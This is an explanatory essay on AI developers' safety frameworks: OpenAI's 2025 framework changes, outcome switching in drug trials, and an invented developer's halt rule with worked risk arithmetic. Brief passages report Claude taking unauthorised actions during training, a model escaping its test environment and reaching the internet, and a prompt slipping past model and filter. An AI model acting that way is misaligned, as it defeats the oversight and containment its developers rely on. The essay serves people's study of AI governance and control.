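In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and most of what it had called autonomy, to a list of topics for further research. The first worked example in the 2023 version was a model with High persuasive ability, which OpenAI would have had to hold back until safeguards reduced the risk to Medium. The 2025 version doesn't require any action in response to the same result.

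OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its new definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would handle them by restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse. It argued that nuclear risks are hard to study outside a classified setting, and that anyone building a weapon would still need fissile material and special equipment.

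OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium grades, because they had played no practical part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, defends the lower grades as a scale that helped people think about how capable different models were. A model's move from Low to Medium warned outsiders, even if OpenAI didn't have to act on it.

One definition became stricter. In the 2023 version, a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model would ever do. The 2025 version changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which made it easier for a model like Astra to qualify as Critical.

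The rule for a Critical model, however, lost some of its detail:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI needs before it continues development | Enough safeguards in place to bring the risk down to High | "Specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| Work that may continue during a halt | Development that improves safety | No exception listed |
| Evidence about the model's own behaviour | "Dependable evidence" that it won't start Critical-level tasks unless told to | An approach that "will need to be robust" to misalignment |

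The 2025 version's general rules still require adequate safeguards during development, but the older wording would have made the dispute over Astra much simpler. It would have allowed the safety work that OpenAI continued in August 2026, and OpenAI could not have claimed that writing down a standard was enough to resume its other work.

OpenAI's change log for the 2025 version lists 12 key changes and explains several. It includes the decision to give less priority to safety drills, which the 2023 version had recommended at least once a year. But it leaves out a change to outside checks. In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its test results and safeguards, whereas in 2025 it promised to work with outside evaluators if it decided that a release warranted it and they were available.

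The permission to lower safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model was also absent from the 2023 framework, but OpenAI presents it in the log as part of an effort to "clarify our focus on marginal risk". A reader who relied on the log would have known that something about rivals had changed, but not that OpenAI had created an exception.

SaferAI's December 2025 comparison of 12 developers also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions of their frameworks without a clear justification.

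### A rewrite after the model arrived

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to a model at the Critical level of its April 2025 framework.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. It had concluded 11 days earlier that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI wanted a broader approach that combined its safeguards across training and release, and it intended to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way and that most of the framework dated from 2023.

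OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December 2026. When it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it linked to its announcement of the April 2025 framework. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how the company contains, tests and monitors its models but doesn't appear to replace the framework.

The framework is overdue for a rewrite because it has no standard for the kind of model OpenAI now sells. But OpenAI already knows Astra's test results, and customers already use the model, so if Astra meets a new Critical standard, that will be weak evidence that it is safe. OpenAI could strengthen the evidence by explaining how it chose each pass mark and by asking people who haven't seen Astra's scores to set some of the marks.

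### Switched outcomes in drug trials

In medical research, changing the standard after the fact is called outcome switching. Before a trial starts, researchers register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. They switch outcomes if they later report different ones without disclosing the change.

The practice can make useless drugs look effective. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one looks significant is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If the researchers publish that outcome as though it were the one they had planned to test, readers will think the chance of a false alarm was 5%.

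In the Oxford-based COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials published in five leading medical journals with the outcomes that each trial's researchers had specified beforehand. They found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of the trials (87%). On average, each trial reported about five new outcomes without declaring that they were new. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

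The COMPare team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers declared the change in their paper. Some editors disputed the team's method, partly because entries in trial registries can be incomplete or out of date. The count doesn't show that the researchers meant to mislead anyone, since some may have forgotten what they registered.

AI developers do better than these trials in one respect, because they usually announce new versions of their frameworks. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for some revisions, though its version list has none for the two largest, 2.0 and 3.0. But a trial registry is run by someone other than the researchers and keeps a dated record they can't quietly edit. AI developers keep their own records, and outsiders often can't tell which test a company planned to use before it saw the results.

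### Telling repair from evasion

Four questions help to distinguish a repaired standard from one that a company has bent to fit a result:

1. Did the company make the change before it knew the result?
2. Did it log the change and give its reasons?
3. Did it also report the result under the old standard?
4. Who approved the change?

The table applies them to Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard in May 2025 and OpenAI's removal of persuasion a month earlier.

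| Question | Anthropic's security standard | OpenAI's removal of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result? | Probably not; the standard first applied eight days later | Apparently; OpenAI considered its models safe to release in every area it tracked |
| Logged with reasons? | Yes, in detail | Yes |
| Old standard also reported? | Not in the notes on the change | No; OpenAI promises to publish results only for the risks it still tracks |
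| Who approved it? | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, under Anthropic's usual procedure | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, under OpenAI's usual procedure |

The timing of Anthropic's change makes it the more suspicious of the two, even though its reasons were more specific and a more independent group approved it. The change may still have been right. A security expert could examine the claim that insiders add little risk at this level and agree with it, whatever Anthropic's motives were.

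OpenAI's change looks more like an honest decision about the framework's purpose, since no bad result seems to have forced it. But it may have weakened the rules more than Anthropic's change did, because Anthropic kept a security standard with a gap in it, while OpenAI no longer has any threshold for persuasion. The framework won't require OpenAI to respond if a future model can swing a national election.

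Reporting the old result is the easiest of these precautions, but neither company did it. It takes little effort when the old test still works, and a company that has found a better standard has no reason to hide the old result. When the old test no longer works, as with Anthropic's automated research tests, the company can still publish the final scores so that readers can see whether the model became too capable for the test to measure or failed it.

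## Writing a follow-up rule that can be checked

An outsider who has the test results and knows the relevant dates should be able to tell whether a developer followed its own rule. Few of the rules described so far allow this, usually because they leave out a number, a name or a deadline. The rule below supplies all three for Fernhill, an invented developer that sells a model good at finding software flaws and worries that criminals will use it to attack companies. Every figure about Fernhill is also invented. The closest real precedent is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, and many of its details are placeholders too.

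### Pairing a danger with a safeguard

Fernhill first has to decide how much risk it will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a developer write this down as a risk tolerance, such as a yearly chance of a certain amount of damage. From that tolerance, the developer derives paired measures of danger and protection, called key risk indicators and key control indicators. If the controls fall short, "development must be put on hold". SaferAI later used both kinds of indicator as a benchmark for companies' frameworks.

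In their made-up example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Any two of the three numbers determine the third. If a company later raises the score at which protections are required without changing the other two, outsiders can ask which estimate changed.

Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of control keeps the risk within the tolerance. In aviation, the FAA set a tolerance of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and there are decades of flights to compare it with. An AI developer would have to rely mostly on experts' estimates. Those estimates are still worth writing down, because a critic can challenge a number more easily than the word "acceptable". The framework recommends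 doing most of this work before the final training run.

### Fernhill's rule

1. **Trigger.** A check fails if the model solves at least 60% of Fernhill's hacking tasks and more than 12 of 2,000 attempts to get forbidden help from it succeed. An unclear result is a failure. The chief safety officer may also declare a failure on other evidence. Fernhill sets the tasks and limits before training starts, and any change applies only to models it has not yet tested.
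2. **Action.** Fernhill postpones the release and moves everyone already using the model, including staff, back to the previous one. Staff may train or run the failed model only in a closed environment, to find the fault or test a repair.
3. **Decider.** The duty safety officer starts the halt. The chief safety officer, whom Fernhill names publicly along with a deputy, decides when the conditions for ending it have been met. Neither is responsible for sales or launch dates, and the chief executive cannot overrule them.
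4. **Deadlines.** The halt starts within four hours of the end of the test. Within 14 days the chief safety officer must decide to retest, repair or withdraw the model. If that deadline passes, the halt continues and the board's safety committee takes over. Fernhill announces the failure within seven days. Within 30 days of a restart or waiver, it publishes its reasons and the result of every test since the failure.
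5. **Restart and exceptions.** The model must pass two new tests that the repair team has not seen. An outside reviewer must also accept a safety case that explains the failure. The model then returns to 1% of users for a week before anyone else gets it. The safety committee can waive these conditions for up to 30 days, in writing, and must include a prediction that ends the waiver if it proves wrong. A second waiver in a row needs the outside reviewer's consent.

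The first clause protects against a company reinterpreting its standard after seeing the score. A fixed list of tasks will miss dangers that nobody thought of, so the chief safety officer can declare additional failures but cannot overturn any.

The second clause is meant to prevent a dispute like the one over Astra, where the rule required a halt but didn't list the work that could continue. Some work has to continue during a halt. While OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026, it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Fernhill's rule would allow such runs, but only for those purposes and in a closed environment.

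The third clause keeps the decision away from people who need the launch to go ahead. Campos and colleagues instead have a senior manager own each risk and make the decisions, while a chief risk officer advises and challenges that manager. That is sensible for everyday choices, but after a failed check the manager who owns the risk may also be responsible for the launch date. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, would require four groups to agree before risky work continues and give each a "big red button" to stop it in an emergency. The post acknowledges that a company can easily ignore such a system if it isn't committed to it. Fernhill's single named officer is easier to hold responsible than four groups, but also easier to pressure.

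The fourth clause counts time from the end of the test, because otherwise staff could delay the halt by continuing to interpret the result. Four hours would be far too long for a model that was escaping from its test environment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a faster rule for that case, in which OpenAI's systems automatically stop a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

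The fifth clause guards against a model passing by luck, or passing because the repair only taught it the old questions. Restarting in stages is already common practice. After its agents took unauthorised actions, Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning but kept some high-risk training environments closed until it had reviewed them by hand or updated its monitoring (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

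A faulty model may also have affected other models by writing their training data or grading their answers. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for training systems that make these uses easy to trace, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Fernhill's safety case should therefore cover any model that learned from the faulty one.

### Having to prove safety

A developer that relies only on tests can go ahead when its testers find nothing wrong, but one that needs a safety case has to stop until it has given good reasons to believe the model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the developer responsible for explaining why its system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

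Fernhill might argue that criminals can't get useful help because the model refuses most of their requests, a filter catches most of the rest, and staff close the accounts of people who keep trying. It would need evidence for each claim, and evidence that the protections don't all fail together. If someone found a phrase that got past both the model and the filter, the argument would fail even though the model had passed its tests. The halt would then resume until Fernhill had a better argument.

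Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). OpenAI's September guidelines apply the idea to training and call for auditors to have enough access to verify the case, according to Bu. The senior people in charge of a run should answer for the case in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to find its flaws early.

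The main objection is that nobody knows how to make such an argument rigorous for AI. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Safety engineers usually list the hazards and then show that they have dealt with each one, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) explains, but a developer can't do that for hazards it hasn't discovered.

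Feakins and colleagues think the existing AI safety cases also start too late. Most consist of an argument, made once a model is finished, that testers couldn't find a serious problem. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during tests. They want safety cases to begin with the design and continue until the system is withdrawn. Otherwise the result may be "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases is bad for a developer's thinking and that the developer should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

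A rule-writer has to decide how strong the safety case must be. If it has to be as strong as one for a nuclear reactor, Fernhill may never restart its model, but the requirement is worthless if any well-written document will do. Fernhill's rule therefore requires two passed tests as well as a safety case, so a persuasive argument can't make up for a bad score. The outside reviewer still has to judge whether the safety case is persuasive, and two good reviewers could disagree.

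### One bad result under three designs

Suppose Fernhill's new model solves 70% of the hacking tasks, and 19 of the 2,000 attempts to get forbidden help succeed. It is Friday afternoon, ten days before the launch, and 500 customers are already trying the model.

With 19 successes, the measured rate is 0.95%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.4%. The sales team will probably say that the model passed, since 0.95% is just under the 1% that Fernhill will tolerate. Fernhill chose a limit of 12 successes because a model with a true rate of 1% would rarely have 12 or fewer.

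**An automatic halt** puts the 500 customers back on the old model by Friday evening. If the true rate is 0.6%, Fernhill has delayed a safe product. A mistake in the scoring software would have caused the same delay. After a few false alarms, staff may press for a looser limit or avoid running the test close to a launch. The shutdown can also fail, as OpenAI's did in September 2026. Automatic halts work best when the trigger is unmistakable and a short stop does little harm.

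**A review with a deadline** gives a committee 14 days to decide while the model stays in use. The committee might find the scoring mistake and avoid a pointless halt, but any criminals among the 500 customers keep their access during the review. The launch is also four days before the deadline, so the committee could decide too late unless the rule says that the launch must wait. The decision could also come too late if the committee can't agree by the deadline and the rule has no default.

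**With no rule**, what happens depends on who reads the result. The head of testing might phone the chief executive that evening and have the model withdrawn within an hour, faster than under either rule. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without a rule that clearly required it. But the result could also sit in a report until after the launch, without anyone having decided to ignore it or having to defend that decision.

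Fernhill's rule requires a halt before the review. Its main weakness is therefore false alarms, and whether they are tolerable depends on how common they are and how much harm each one causes.

### How many failing models are unsafe

Suppose 5% of models are unsafe. The test catches 90% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Fail the test | Pass the test | Total |
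|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 failing models, 45 are unsafe (about 32%), compared with 5 of the 860 passing models (0.6%). A failing model is therefore about 55 times as likely to be unsafe as a passing one. Staff at Fernhill might still reasonably conclude that the test is usually wrong, because about two in three halts would be false alarms. The test is right 90% of the time, but there are so many more safe models that its mistakes about them outnumber the unsafe models it catches.

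These figures also show why Fernhill requires two new tests. If a failing model passes one retest, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 32% to 5%, its level before any testing. After a second pass, the chance falls to 0.6%, the same as for a model that passed the first time. About 77 of the 95 safe models would pass both retests and could move on to the safety case, compared with fewer than one of the 45 unsafe models.

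That calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If all three miss the same trick, the extra passes are much weaker evidence, so a different team should write the new tests. The result also depends on the starting figure of 5%. If only 1% of models were unsafe, about 8% of those that fail would be unsafe.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose a pause costs $20 million, including what customers lose by waiting, and would prevent a harm that would cost $5 billion. The pause is worth its cost if the chance of that harm is above 0.4% (20 ÷ 5,000).

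The chance that a model causes the harm is the chance that it is unsafe multiplied by the chance that an unsafe model would cause it. A model that has failed the test has a 32% chance of being unsafe. If an unsafe model would lead to a $5 billion attack 5% of the time, the chance of an attack is 32% × 5%, or 1.6%. That is four times the break-even figure, so Fernhill should pause even though the model is probably safe.

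A pause may prevent only part of the harm, for instance because the repair doesn't fully work, or because a rival releases a similar model and attackers who can't use Fernhill's may use that one. The break-even chance is then the cost of the pause divided by the product of the harm's size and the share of it that the pause prevents. Some of Fernhill's customers may also leave if a rival releases a similar model.

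| Invented case | Harm prevented | Cost of pause | Break-even chance | Worth it at 1.6%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pause prevents all the harm | 100% | $20 million | 0.4% | Yes |
| The repair only half works | 50% | $20 million | 0.8% | Yes |
| Four in five attackers switch to a rival | 20% | $20 million | 2% | No |
| The same, and customers leave too | 20% | $50 million | 5% | No |

The third row illustrates the argument companies make for adjusting their rules to what their competitors do. The result changes if the rival pauses too. At 1.6%, the expected harm is $80 million. If only Fernhill pauses, it prevents $16 million of that harm at a cost of $20 million. If both companies pause and attackers have nowhere else to go, they prevent all $80 million at a cost of $40 million. Each company can lose by pausing alone, even though the public gains if both pause.

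OpenAI has proposed coordination for this reason. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports combining collective action by developers with government measures that change their incentives. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later suggested shared thresholds and said developers should have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

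Even without a rival, Fernhill may not want to pause when it should. If it expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage from an attack, its break-even chance is 4%, ten times the public's, so it would go ahead at 1.6% and leave other people with most of the risk. This is a good reason not to let a company make the calculation alone after it has seen the result.

The case for pausing is much stronger for harms on the scale that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* aims to prevent. If the harm would cost $200 billion, a $20 million pause that prevented it would break even at a 0.01% chance of the harm, or at 0.05% if the pause prevented only a fifth of it. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues on similar grounds that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too many restrictions. This arithmetic supports her view when the pause is short, but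 a long industry-wide halt would cost far more than $20 million and would need its own calculation.

The least certain number is the 5% chance that an unsafe model leads to an attack. At 1%, Fernhill shouldn't pause even in the best case, and at 20% it should pause in all four cases. Nobody can measure that chance well enough to settle an argument about it. Fernhill should choose its estimate before the test, publish it, and revise it only for later models.

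### A checklist for an existing rule

Reviewers should answer these questions from the text of the rule, without giving the company credit for promises made elsewhere. If they have time for only one, they should ask what happens when nobody decides by the deadline.

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Would two outsiders agree that the check failed? | A score or a precise description, set before the test | "Significant" or "unacceptable", with no definition |
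| What if the result is unclear? | It is a failure | The rule doesn't cover it |
| Can the company change the standard after a result? | Only for later models | Yes, with an explanation afterwards |
| What has to stop? | Training, internal use and release, each covered separately | "Pause", with no scope |
| What may continue? | Listed repair and safety work | The company decides at the time |
| Who decides? | A named person with no launch to deliver | "Leadership" |
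| Who can overrule a halt? | Only the board, publicly | The chief executive, privately |
| When does the clock start? | When the test ends | When the review ends |
| What happens if nobody decides in time? | The halt continues | The work continues |
| What ends the halt? | New tests, and a check by someone outside the project | "Adequate" safeguards |
| Does the company count every retest? | Yes, and it publishes them all | It publishes only the pass |
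| Do waivers expire? | Yes, and each renewal is harder to get | They last until someone objects |
| Will outsiders hear about failures? | All of them, by a fixed date | Only those the company chooses to announce |
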